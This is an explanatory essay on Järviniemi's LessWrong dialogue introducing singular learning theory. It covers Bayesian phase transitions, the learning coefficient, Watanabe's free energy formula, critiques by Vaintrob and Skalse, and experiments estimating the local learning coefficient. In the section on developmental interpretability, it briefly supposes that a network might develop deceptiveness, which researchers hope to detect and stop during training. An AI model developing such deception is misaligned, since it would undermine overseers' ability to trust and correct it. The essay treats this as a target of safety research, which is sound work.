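# Olli Järviniemi's "Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory"

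## The post and its first example, a sudden jump in Bayesian learning

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the internal numbers can produce the same behaviour, and it has drawn attention because neural networks are such models. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast episode, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has been trying to apply it to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

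*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* is a short explanation of the theory for people who won't watch the lectures. Olli Järviniemi posted it on the forum LessWrong on 8 July 2024, where it has an estimated reading time of eight minutes. He came to the subject from other fields. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Olli Järviniemi* page lists a 2023 doctorate from the University of Turku on problems in number theory, and several of his other posts from 2024 are about deception in language models.

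Järviniemi explained in a comment under the post that he wrote it as a short overview for his past self, because some very basic points had taken him surprisingly long to grasp when reading about SLT. In particular, as a mathematician with no physics background, he had been put off by the talk of phase transitions, and he had met the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, many times before anyone told him that it measures a volume. He still considered himself a novice, but thought this might even help, since this kind of exposition is perhaps best done "before the curse of knowledge starts hitting".

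Those two points make up the theoretical half of the dialogue. Alice wants a self-contained account that answers all her questions, and Bob, who says he is no expert, gives her one. In the practical half, Alice asks what the theory has to do with networks as engineers actually train them, and Bob describes three experiments, the largest on a language model with 3 million parameters. The conversation ends when Alice asks several hard questions and Bob remembers that he has to leave.

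### Two ways to fit a model

A neural network has a large number, d, of adjustable values called parameters, written together as w. Its loss L(w) is its average prediction error on the data, so lower is better. In SLT, the error on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.

Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start from random parameters, show the network a few examples, nudge every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on those examples, and repeat. Each repetition moves a single network a small step through the space of possible parameters.

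Bayesian learning works on the whole space at once. It begins with a prior, a probability φ(w) for each parameter setting before any data come in. Each setting then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the examples, and the result is the posterior. Because probabilities of separate examples multiply, a setting with average loss L(w) gives n correct answers a joint probability of exp(−nL(w)). The rule is therefore

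posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−nL(w)),

where the sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the total come to one". To get a usable model, one draws a setting at random from the posterior. The n in the exponent gives small differences enormous leverage: if one setting has a loss 0.01 lower than another, then after 1,000 examples the data favour it by a factor of about 22,000.

Nobody can do this for a real network. Bob puts the largest feasible size somewhere between 7 and 7 billion parameters. He starts with the Bayesian case anyway because the mathematics is much cleaner. He winks when Alice asks whether the results will carry over to gradient descent.

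The word "singular" refers to how Watanabe's theory differs from the textbook one. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls a learning problem regular when exactly one parameter setting minimises the loss and the loss curves upwards from it in every direction, like a bowl. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular problem concentrates around that setting and approaches a normal distribution. All other problems are singular, generally including those whose models have layers or hidden variables. Watanabe notes that the loss around the parameters that training finds in a deep network typically curves in far fewer directions than there are parameters.

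### From the theory to an alignment agenda

The link with alignment dates from the summer of 2023. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, announced a two-week meeting from 19 June to 1 July, with a week of streamed tutorials followed by a week of research talks. Lin argued that understanding how a system builds up its knowledge would not solve alignment by itself, but that serious progress probably required it.

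*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out a research programme less than two weeks after the meeting ended. Mechanistic interpretability, the better-known approach, usually takes a fully trained network and tries to identify the features and circuits inside it. Developmental interpretability would follow the network through training and study how its structure forms, one phase transition at a time. A phase transition here means a rapid shift from one kind of model to another. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps in which it develops from an embryo.

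Bob illustrates the contrast with two ways to find out how humans work. You could open one up and look inside, or you could notice that babies grow into children and go through puberty, and ask what is happening at each stage. He says SLT is more like watching the child grow. Alice suspects that nobody yet knows what the equivalent of puberty is for a language model, and Bob agrees.

The hoped-for safety benefit was that researchers who could detect a transition would know when and where to look inside a network. In the best case, they could intervene or stop training before a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness had formed. Hoogland and colleagues planned to run sanity checks on known examples for six months and then build new measuring tools. They also listed ways the programme could fail. Most of a network's structure might form gradually, outside any transition. Transitions might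 be so frequent that no one could sort the important ones from the rest, or each might involve so much of the network that studying it was no easier than studying the whole. Even if researchers found the structures, they might never be able to use them to understand the finished model.

Some of the same people founded a research organisation, Timaeus, to pursue the programme. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced it on 22 October 2023, less than nine months before Järviniemi wrote, and much of the empirical work that Bob describes was newer than the agenda. Timaeus has since become part of Resolution, a nonprofit that Timaeus's leading researchers started with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. According to its founding statement, *Resolution fka Sequent*, the nonprofit aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and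 treats SLT as one bet among several. Reed (2026), who interviewed its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, on 29 June 2026, still called Resolution new.

### The jump between 10,000 and 11,000 examples

Phase transitions are important in this programme, and Bob opens with an example of one. He shows Alice a model's posterior after 10,000 data points, which has a single bump over one region of the parameter axis. When he adds 500 points, a second bump appears some distance away, though one would expect more data to sharpen the bump around the best model. After another 500, almost all the probability has moved to the second bump. A model drawn from the posterior at 11,000 data points is completely different from one drawn at 10,000.

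Alice asks whether the graphs are real. They come from real Bayesian updates, Bob answers, but on a loss function that he made up for the purpose. Järviniemi gave the recipe in his comment. The model has one parameter, with

prior: exp(−(12w)²)

loss: L(w) = (w² + 10⁻²) · ((w − 1)⁴ + 10⁻⁸).

The loss has two low points because it is a product of two factors, one small near w = 0 and the other small near w = 1. The left low point is at w ≈ 0.02, where the loss is about 0.0096. The right one is at w ≈ 1, where the loss is about 10⁻⁸, so the model there is much better. Between them, the loss peaks at about 0.024 at w ≈ 0.31.

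The prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The left-hand low point lies well within it, but the best model, w = 1, is about 17 standard deviations out. The right-hand bump of the posterior therefore peaks below 1, where the pull of the data towards 1 balances the pull of the prior towards 0. This is near 0.78 at 10,000 examples and 0.79 at 11,000, and even a million examples would bring it only to about 0.96.

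Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and adding up the probability under each bump gives the shares below. The last three columns show the reasons for these shares by comparing the right-hand bump with the left-hand one in natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7.

| Examples | Share near w = 0.02 | Share near w = 0.79 | Right bump's gain from lower loss | Its cost from the prior | Its gain from greater width |
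|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 81.6 | 87.7 | 0.9 |
| 10,500 | 75% | 25% | 86.7 | 88.7 | 0.9 |
| 11,000 | 4% | 96% | 91.7 | 89.6 | 0.9 |

At 10,000 examples the right-hand bump is behind by 87.7 − 81.6 − 0.9 = 5.2, so the odds are roughly 180 to 1 against it. Each further example adds about 0.010 to its gain from lower loss and about 0.002 to its penalty from the prior, so the gap shrinks by about 0.008. The two bumps are equally probable at about 10,630 examples, and the right-hand bump's share of the probability rises from a tenth to nine tenths over about 530 examples.

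The underlying quantity therefore changes at a slow, steady rate, and the jump comes from the exponential that turns it into probabilities. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the general case, in which a posterior is concentrated in two separate neighbourhoods. Each has a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation. The neighbourhood with the lower free energy holds nearly all the probability, because the other's contribution is exponentially small. When the order of the two free energies switches, nearly all the probability moves to the other neighbourhood. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and water freezing is an everyday example.

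Järviniemi acknowledged that the toy example is simplified because its loss is a fixed function of w. On real data, the measured loss depends on which examples have been observed, so the timing of the crossing would vary between datasets.

### What causes it

Alice asks why this happens, and Bob answers with the height and width of the bumps. A bump's height represents how well its best model performs, and its width represents how far one can move from that model before performance drops. A mediocre model that tolerates small changes makes a low, wide bump, while an excellent model that needs exact parameters makes a tall, narrow one. With little data, the wide bumps hold most of the probability because one cannot yet locate "the good-but-specific models". As data accumulate, the tall bumps come to hold most of it.

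This is roughly true, but the graphs Alice has just seen do not illustrate it, because in them the better bump is also the wider one. At 10,000 examples its standard deviation is about 0.020, against 0.008 for the bump near 0.02. Its width helps it, as the last column of the table shows, but very little. If the trade-off between performance and robustness were all that mattered, the right-hand side would have led from early on. With a flat prior instead of the bell curve, the region to the right of the hump already holds about seven times as much probability as the region to the left after only 100 examples.

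The prior alone delays the jump. At w = 0.79 the prior density is around 10⁻³⁹ of its value at zero, and it takes more than ten thousand examples to make up the difference. Dividing the initial handicap of about 88 (the prior's penalty less the small gain from width) by the advantage of 0.0083 per example puts the jump at about 10,600 examples. Doubling the width of the prior moves it to about 2,600. In the comment, Järviniemi called the example "kind of silly" because he was just giving the best model a very low prior so that it would show up late, and he referred readers who wanted better examples to two research papers. In the dialogue itself, Bob admits to having crafted the loss but does not mention that the prior behind these graphs nearly rules out the better model, so a reader who stops at the end of the post will think the graphs show a tradeoff between height and width.

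The example is also an odd choice for introducing *singular* learning theory, because the problem is just barely regular by Watanabe's strict definition. A single setting, w ≈ 0.998, minimises the loss, and the loss curves upwards there, though its second derivative is only about 0.00004. Two ordinary parabolic basins with a sufficiently lopsided prior would produce the same kind of jump. Hoogland and colleagues write that in classical theory the posterior settles gradually around the true parameter and cannot jump around. That holds once n is large enough for the normal approximation to apply, but the example shows that a jump can happen before then. Järviniemi's formula proves that jumps exist. SLT makes the stronger claim that singular models usually learn through jumps and that the geometry of the loss causes them.

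Evidence for that claim has to come from models that nobody designed around a prior. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports posteriors that fluctuate between competing configurations in mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks. Its experiments increase the weight of the data in the posterior instead of adding examples. They find peaks in a measure of fluctuation, which suggest a transition but show it less clearly than Bob's graphs do.

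The closest match to what Bob describes is a paper that Järviniemi recommended, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* by Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023). It expresses the free energy of each region as the sum of three terms: n times the loss of the region's best model, the logarithm of n times the region's learning coefficient (a measure of complexity), and a constant that includes the prior's weight on the region. Järviniemi's jump comes entirely from the constant, whereas the jumps that Chen and colleagues describe come from the complexity term. The posterior is concentrated in simple regions with a higher loss while data are scarce, and shifts to more complex regions with a lower loss as n grows.

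Chen and colleagues tested this on a small network that has to store six features in two dimensions. It can arrange five features in a regular pentagon and neglect the sixth, or fit all six into a hexagon. The hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 but raises the learning coefficient from 7 to 8.5. When they sampled the posterior at increasing values of n, they observed the main transition that the formula predicted.

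## The learning coefficient and Watanabe's formula

The complexity term in Chen and colleagues' formula leads to the dialogue's second main idea. Bob has called some models fragile and others robust, and Alice finds the words vague. Bob makes them precise by starting from a parameter setting w₀ at the bottom of a basin and measuring how much of the basin has a loss of at most L(w₀) + ε, where ε is small and positive. This is a length with one parameter, an area with two, and a volume V(ε) in general. V(ε) is large for a robust model and small for a fragile one. Bob asks how fast it shrinks as ε goes to zero.

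### Alice's bowl

Alice solves the problem for an ordinary minimum. The slopes there are zero, so if the second derivatives are all positive, the loss near w₀ rises like c₁x₁² + … + c_d x_d². She sets the constants to 1 because they only stretch the region, which becomes x₁² + … + x_d² ≤ ε. This region fits inside the cube where every coordinate lies between −√ε and √ε, which has volume (2√ε)^d. It also contains the cube where every coordinate lies between 0 and √(ε/d), which has volume (ε/d)^(d/2). Both volumes are constants times ε^(d/2), so V(ε) also scales as ε^(d/2). Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore shrinks V(ε) by a factor of 100 with two parameters and 10²⁰ with 20 parameters.

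Alice can ignore the constants because she only wants the exponent, but their effect on the volume can be enormous. If every cᵢ is four times as large, the bowl is half as wide in every direction. With 1,000 parameters, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, but the exponent is still 500.

### Flat directions and crossings

A neural network's architecture builds flat directions into its loss, so Alice is wrong to assume that a second derivative is almost never exactly zero. Her assumption would hold for a function picked at random. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might output abx. If the correct output is x, every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, since doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. These pairs form a curve along which the loss is flat. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026)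 lists symmetries, redundant parameters and scaling invariances like this one as the reasons deep networks are typically singular.

Alice's argument needs little change when the loss is constant along some directions. One can leave those out and count the rest, so if the loss is bowl-shaped in r of the d directions, the volume scales as ε^(r/2). Cullen and colleagues derive such a count for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. At a typical solution, a unit with 20 incoming and 10 outgoing weights counts as 29 directions, because one of the 30 only rescales the weights without changing what the network computes.

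The bowl picture fails more seriously if the correct output is zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², which vanishes along both axes, and at the origin, where they cross, every second derivative is zero. Counting curved directions there would give the model zero effective dimensions, although its output does change as one moves away from the axes. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, uses a case like this to argue that dimension needs a new definition. Watanabe's general law supplies one:

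V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient, which mathematicians also call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The constant c includes the prior's weight on the region. Near its minimum, a smooth loss rises no faster than some quadratic bowl, so λ is at most d/2. The effective number of parameters is 2λ, which need not be a whole number. For the one-parameter loss x⁴, the region x⁴ ≤ ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and the model has half an effective parameter.

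Two losses on the square [−1, 1]² show how large the difference can be. For x² + y², the region where the loss is at most ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For x²y², the region is a thin cross along the axes, where |xy| ≤ √ε, with area 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.031 | 1.3 | 42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 710 |
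| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

Readers of *My impression of singular learning theory*, another LessWrong post, argued over this same loss. The theory implies that nearly optimal settings concentrate around the crossing, even though every point on the two axes gives the same function. This concentration increases slowly as ε shrinks, because λ is 1/2 at every point of the axes and only m is higher at the origin. A central square of side 0.2, which covers 1% of the area, contains 18% of the nearly optimal settings at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹².

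As one commenter there noted, this definition of λ requires only calculus, and the theory's algebraic geometry comes in when one tries to compute it. Computing λ is easy when the loss is a product of even powers, such as x^(2k₁) · y^(2k₂). Then λ is the smallest of the fractions 1/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of variables that attain it. Watanabe uses a theorem called resolution of singularities to bring any suitable loss into this form by a change of coordinates, with a correction for how much the change stretches volume. For example, substituting y = xv turns the bowl x² + y² into x²(1 + v²), and a small area dx dy becomes |x| dx dv. The power of x is 2 in the loss and 1 in the stretching factor, which gives the correct value, λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

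### From volume to probability

In the posterior, a setting with extra loss ΔL has its weight reduced by a factor of exp(−nΔL). This factor is close to 1 while ΔL is well below 1/n and negligible once ΔL is well above it. A basin's total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n). Inserting the general law for V and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

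F ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

People usually shorten this to F ≈ nL + λ log n. If the basin is a bowl, λ = d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that penalises a model for its number of parameters.

A commenter on Järviniemi's post asked why a volume is called the "learning coefficient". λ is actually the rate at which a volume shrinks, and the name comes from another of Watanabe's results. If some setting of the model is exactly right, the expected extra loss of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n, so λ is the coefficient in the learning curve.

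The formula gives the tradeoff between loss and complexity that was missing from Bob's graphs. Suppose basin A's loss is 0.01 higher than basin B's, but A has λ = 1 and B has λ = 5, with all other terms equal. Then A's loss term is larger by 0.01n, and B's complexity term is larger by 4 log n.

| Examples | A's extra cost from loss | B's extra cost from complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
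| 1,000 | 10.0 | 27.6 | 45 million to 1 for A |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 8 to 1 for A |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 11 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 8 million to 1 for B |

The switch comes near n = 3,230, but the constant terms can move it a lot. If B's constant term were also worse by 10, which corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in volume or prior weight, the switch would come near n = 4,350.

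According to Murfet, a mathematician and one of the main advocates of SLT in alignment, the only real requirement for such a switch at large enough n is that the later basin have the higher learning coefficient. Otherwise the later basin would have both lower loss and lower complexity, and only the constant could count against it, as the prior did in Järviniemi's one-parameter example.

Bob tells Alice that a smaller exponent gives a basin a larger share of the posterior, "exponentially so". When two basins have the same loss, the share of the one with the lower λ is larger by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. This factor is exponential in the difference in λ, but only polynomial in n. Bob probably had in mind that a difference of 100 in λ means a factor of n¹⁰⁰. In the example, A's advantage from simplicity is n⁴, so doubling the data multiplies it by 16. B's advantage from lower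 loss is exp(0.01n), so doubling the data from 3,230 examples multiplies it by about 10¹⁴. This is why the basin with lower loss always gets the larger share eventually, however complex it is.

### What the theorem covers

Bob also claims "hard proof" that Bayesian learning selects models for both accuracy and λ. The proof exists, but it requires that the examples be independent draws from one source, that the prior be positive and continuous around w₀, and that the loss be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) also assumes a bounded parameter space and a parameter setting that reproduces the true distribution exactly. No such setting is likely to exist for a language model. Versions of the theorem without that assumption need a technical condition on how much losses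 vary between examples. Most importantly, the theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity while the model stays fixed.

Even where the theorem applies, λ is hard to calculate. Mathematicians know exact values for a few families, such as deep networks without nonlinearities. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ for any two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients. For larger networks, mathematicians mostly have upper bounds. According to *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026), the bound for a wide network with M inputs grows as its width to the power M/(M + 1), which is the square root of the width for one input and almost the width itself for many.

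### Vaintrob's objection: real datasets may be too small

Later in the dialogue, Bob calls SLT "the right way of thinking about the Bayesian setting". Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher who has done experiments with the learning coefficient, disputes this. In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepted that the formula is correct for large enough n but argued that n may need to be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He called the theorem "true but boring" for realistic models.

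He also thinks exact singularities are too delicate to rely on. One of his examples is a network that must reproduce a fixed matrix as a product of two others. The relevant volume depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. SLT makes a clean prediction when some singular values are exactly zero and there is enough data to distinguish the rest from zero. In the weight matrices of trained networks, the singular values decline gradually, the i-th being roughly i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5), with no gap separating the small ones from the large ones. Vaintrob found that treating the small ones as zero in this case gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

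Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, examines a test case that should favour the theory, in which a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 parameters has to learn to output zero. Each hidden unit applies the S-shaped function tanh to its input. Vaintrob splits the network's output into standard wave-like patterns called Hermite polynomials. The loss is the sum of their squared amplitudes, which fall off very quickly as the patterns become more complicated. With n examples, any pattern that contributes much less than 1/n to the loss makes no practical difference, so the network behaves as if it had one parameter for each remaining pattern. By this reasoning, the effective λ should grow as the square of log n until it reaches its limit, and the results of a sampling experiment matched this prediction. Vaintrob put the limit at 64 and concluded that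 a dataset would have to be astronomically large to reach it.

That number was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student working on SLT at the University of Melbourne, commented on the post that the true λ is far lower, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob to say the same. Kurumadani's formula gives about 5.65 for such a network if its inputs are bounded. The calculation starts with 128, the number of incoming weights, and subtracts the degrees of the terms in the power series of tanh, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first eleven degrees add up to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the twelfth. This gives about 11.3 terms, and λ is half of that.

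Vaintrob conceded the error but thought the basic problem remained, because the free energy still stays below the theory's prediction until the dataset is very large. But the correction weakens his example. If each pattern adds at most 1/2 to the effective λ, reaching 64 requires 128 patterns, whereas reaching 5.65 requires about a dozen, which would take far less data. Gerraty also objected to the claim that the activation function hardly matters. In some networks, including linear ones and some with the common ReLU activation, λ does not depend on the width, so the amount of data required need not grow with the width. Vaintrob agreed about the linear case. Another commenter suggested that a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet already dealt with the patterns Vaintrob described, but Vaintrob replied that the paper was still about pure geometry.

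His general point survives these corrections. At a given n, the posterior depends on the volume at ε ≈ 1/n, while λ describes how that volume shrinks in the limit. In Järviniemi's toy loss, for example, the best model has λ = 1/2 by the strict definition, but at any extra loss much above 10⁻¹⁰ its basin is shaped like a fourth power, for which λ would be 1/4. In a large network, constant-factor differences in width, like those Alice discarded, can add up over thousands of directions and outweigh the λ log n term at any realistic n. Vaintrob rejects the assumption that the measured number describes a singularity, but he does not dispute that basin volume governs Bayesian learning or that researchers can usefully measure it. So Bob's account of volume is better supported than his claim that posteriors at realistic dataset sizes select for the exponent λ.

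### Skalse's objection: a low λ need not mean good generalisation

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Even if Bayesian learning favours a low λ, that does not explain why neural networks generalise well to data they have not seen. His example is a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree up to four. It satisfies the theory's assumptions, but its designer can give an implausible function a lower λ than a plausible one by choosing how the parameters determine the polynomial.

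The model (1 + w³)x² has a single parameter, w. If the true function is x², the best setting is w = 0, where the loss grows as w⁶, so λ = 1/6. If the true function is zero, the best setting is w = −1, where the loss grows as (w + 1)², so λ = 1/2. By this measure x² is simpler than zero, but only because of how the designer wrote the model.

Murfet accepted this and replied that λ measures how hard it is, within a given model, to refine a nearly correct setting further. It was never meant to measure simplicity in the absolute sense of the shortest program that computes a function. He then divided the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-n limit and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is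 why neural networks in particular do so well on natural data. SLT had no deep explanation for this, though it reduced the question to why these networks achieve low values of the loss, λ and a second quantity, the singular fluctuation.

Skalse answered that this second question was his criticism. The first had never seemed very mysterious to him, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner would consider every computable model. He agreed that his polynomial machine was pathological and that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in real networks. But he wanted a proof of that link, which the theory does not provide. He preferred to study directly which functions a network's parameters tend to produce.

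Vaintrob defended SLT in this exchange. He argued that light follows the locally fastest path even when that path is not the simplest, and that a prediction relative to a loss landscape can be informative in the same way. At the time, he also thought real datasets were large enough for approximate singularities to be visible, which is hard to reconcile with his later posts.

Murfet agreed that some introductions to SLT had led readers to think it explained more about generalisation than it did. He had met people at the 2023 Berkeley meeting who believed it had solved the second question. He wrote that, for now, he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training.

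## Whether the theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

The results so far concern Bayesian learning, and nobody trains a large network that way. In *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, Alice objects that "this is not SGD". Bob concedes that gradient descent makes only local changes, does not explore the whole parameter space and may meet barriers it cannot cross. He still thinks the theory is relevant, mainly because experiments have shown that it is useful. He adds that simplified models of SGD correspond to Bayesian learning, and that a theory that is right about the Bayesian case is a reasonable starting point for SGD.

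That last argument is little more than a reason to try the theory. The argument about simplified models has a definite basis. SGD computes each gradient from a few examples, so every step contains random error. If this error were Gaussian noise of constant size, equal in all directions, SGD would wander through parameter space and, given enough time, visit each region in proportion to a kind of posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues rely on this approximation, which dates from 2017, but acknowledge that a complete theoretical link between the posterior and SGD is still missing. Bob's case therefore depends on the experiments, because in real networks the noise varies with location and direction, and training stops long before a network could visit every basin.

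### Two kinds of phase transition

Järviniemi's graphs show a jump between posteriors for different amounts of data. In training, the dataset usually stays the same while a single network's parameters change. Chen and colleagues say a network undergoes a dynamical transition when it stays near one critical point of the loss (where all the slopes are zero) for a while and is later near another. On a graph of the loss, this looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop. A jump in the posterior need not coincide with a dynamical transition.

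Järviniemi warned in his comment against concluding that SGD cannot jump because its steps are small. The parameters do move gradually, but people care about the network's higher-level properties, and those can change abruptly. For example, suppose the network that outputs abx when it should output x has loss ½(ab − 1)², both weights start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so at first both grow by only 1% per step. The product ab takes about 580 steps to reach 0.1 but only about 220 more to reach 0.9, even though no step changes either weight by more than 0.004.

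### How researchers estimate the learning coefficient

To compare SGD with the theory, researchers need λ for the basin that a trained network is in, which they call the local learning coefficient (LLC). The usual method, which Lau, Murfet and Wei published in 2023, measures how much the loss rises when one shakes the parameters:

1. Record the loss L(w\*) at the trained parameters w\*.
2. Start a random walk there. Each step combines a move downhill, a pull back towards w\* and random noise: w ← w − (η/2) · [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √η · noise.
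3. Average the loss over the points that the walk visits.
4. Subtract the starting loss and rescale: λ̂ = nβ · (average L(w) − L(w\*)).

Here η is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull, and nβ, usually n/log n, sets the weight of the loss relative to the noise. The pull is meant to keep the walk in the same basin.

Without the pull, each direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds ½ to the estimate regardless of steepness, because the walk moves less far along steeper directions. Directions in which the loss rises as x⁴ add ¼ and flat ones add nothing. These are the same contributions as in the volume exponent, so the method recovers λ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) calculate in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that with the pull, a parabolic direction with curvature μ instead adds ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ), which is close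 to ½ for steep directions and close to zero for shallow ones. The estimate therefore depends on the settings, unlike λ.

### The experiments that Bob cites

Chen and colleagues studied a small network that stores six features in two dimensions. It is the best place to compare Bayesian learning with SGD because many of its learning coefficients are known exactly. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 examples, and their posterior samples switched between 600 and 700. They also trained networks with SGD for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples, starting near a square that stores only four features so that the runs would cross several plateaus. They started a separate set of 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus matched the polygons that dominate the posterior, and the estimated LLC rose whenever the loss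 dropped.

They therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that for every transition in SGD training there is a Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Bob correctly reports both the hypothesis and that its converse fails. The clearest transition in the posterior is from pentagon to hexagon, and SGD never made it. The sequence of transitions that went furthest ended at a pentagon that also outputs a constant guess for the neglected sixth feature. This arrangement's learning coefficient is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's, but its loss is higher (0.062 against 0.048). Apart from its constant term, the free energy formula gives no reason to prefer this arrangement at any n, so the route SGD took through parameter space must have mattered.

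The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues inferred the Bayesian counterparts of SGD transitions from losses and learning coefficients, and their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions. With fewer than about 400 examples, they could not reliably classify their posterior samples. Their estimator of the learning coefficient λ gave impossible negative values at the most singular arrangements, but still ranked the arrangements correctly.

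Bob's second source is a hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob's *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023). They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. A network can memorise the answers it has seen or learn a rule that also works for new pairs. For comparison, they trained similar networks on tables of random answers, which a network can only memorise. The estimated LLC was about 8p for the networks that had learned the rule and about 0.8p² plus a constant for those that had memorised, where 0.8p² is the number of training pairs. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 and 500 plus the constant.

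The theoretical value for a single addition circuit was 4p, so the estimates were too high by a factor of two. Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected an error of more than a factor of ten. They suggested that the low-loss region around each network might involve two circuits at once. The estimates depended little on how many circuits a network had learned. At p = 53, the number of circuits varied from four to seven, while the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other.

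Bob concludes from this project that one can learn about generalisation without testing a model on new inputs. But the memorising and generalising networks were trained on different tasks, so their LLCs do not show that the estimate can distinguish two solutions of the same task. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates during training on modular addition are more relevant. These estimates used only training data but still followed the test loss. To get them, Panickssery and Vaintrob had to restrict the random walk to directions perpendicular to the gradient, which they called an ad hoc extension of the method. A commenter on the project's post could not tell from the curve where generalisation began, and suspected that the LLC was rising only because the training loss was falling.

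The largest experiment Bob mentions is in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, by Murfet and others. They trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, with 3 million parameters on Internet text and estimated its LLC throughout. They used these estimates and other measurements to divide training into stages. In one stage the model learned how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur, and in another it formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. During another stage, the LLC fell while the loss stayed relatively constant. Murfet had predicted such stages from the free energy formula in mid-2023. They are better evidence for the theory than the parts of the curve where the LLC rises, because an LLC that only mirrored the loss would not behave this way.

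### Checks against exact values

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the estimator on models with a known λ. One was a linear network with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, for which λ = ½r(200 − r). The estimates followed a curve of the same shape, with coefficients 13 to 14% too small.

The results for polynomials were further from the theory. A polynomial's λ should be about half its degree, but the estimates were lower, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Narrowing the interval makes the loss nearly flat in some directions. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x⁵⁰ is never larger than 10⁻¹⁵, so changing its coefficient has no measurable effect on the loss. Above degree 499, the 500 training points also leave some coefficients undetermined. Lakkapragada says that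 restricting the inputs creates singularities, because different coefficients can then give the same function. This cannot be right, since two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The deviation fits Vaintrob's view that such estimates count the directions that matter at a given resolution, whether or not there is a true singularity.

### Away from a minimum, and at a billion parameters

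At the end of the dialogue, Alice asks whether the learning coefficient is meaningful only at local optima, which one presumably cannot find for a large model. By definition, it is meaningful only there. The estimator still produces a number elsewhere, but it can be nonsense. Suppose a model has a single parameter with loss ½(w − b)², and training stops at w = 0. With γ = 100 and nβ = 636, the estimate is 0.43 if b = 0, which is close to the correct ½. If b = 0.1, the estimate is −2.7, because the random walk reaches parameters with lower loss than the point where training stopped.

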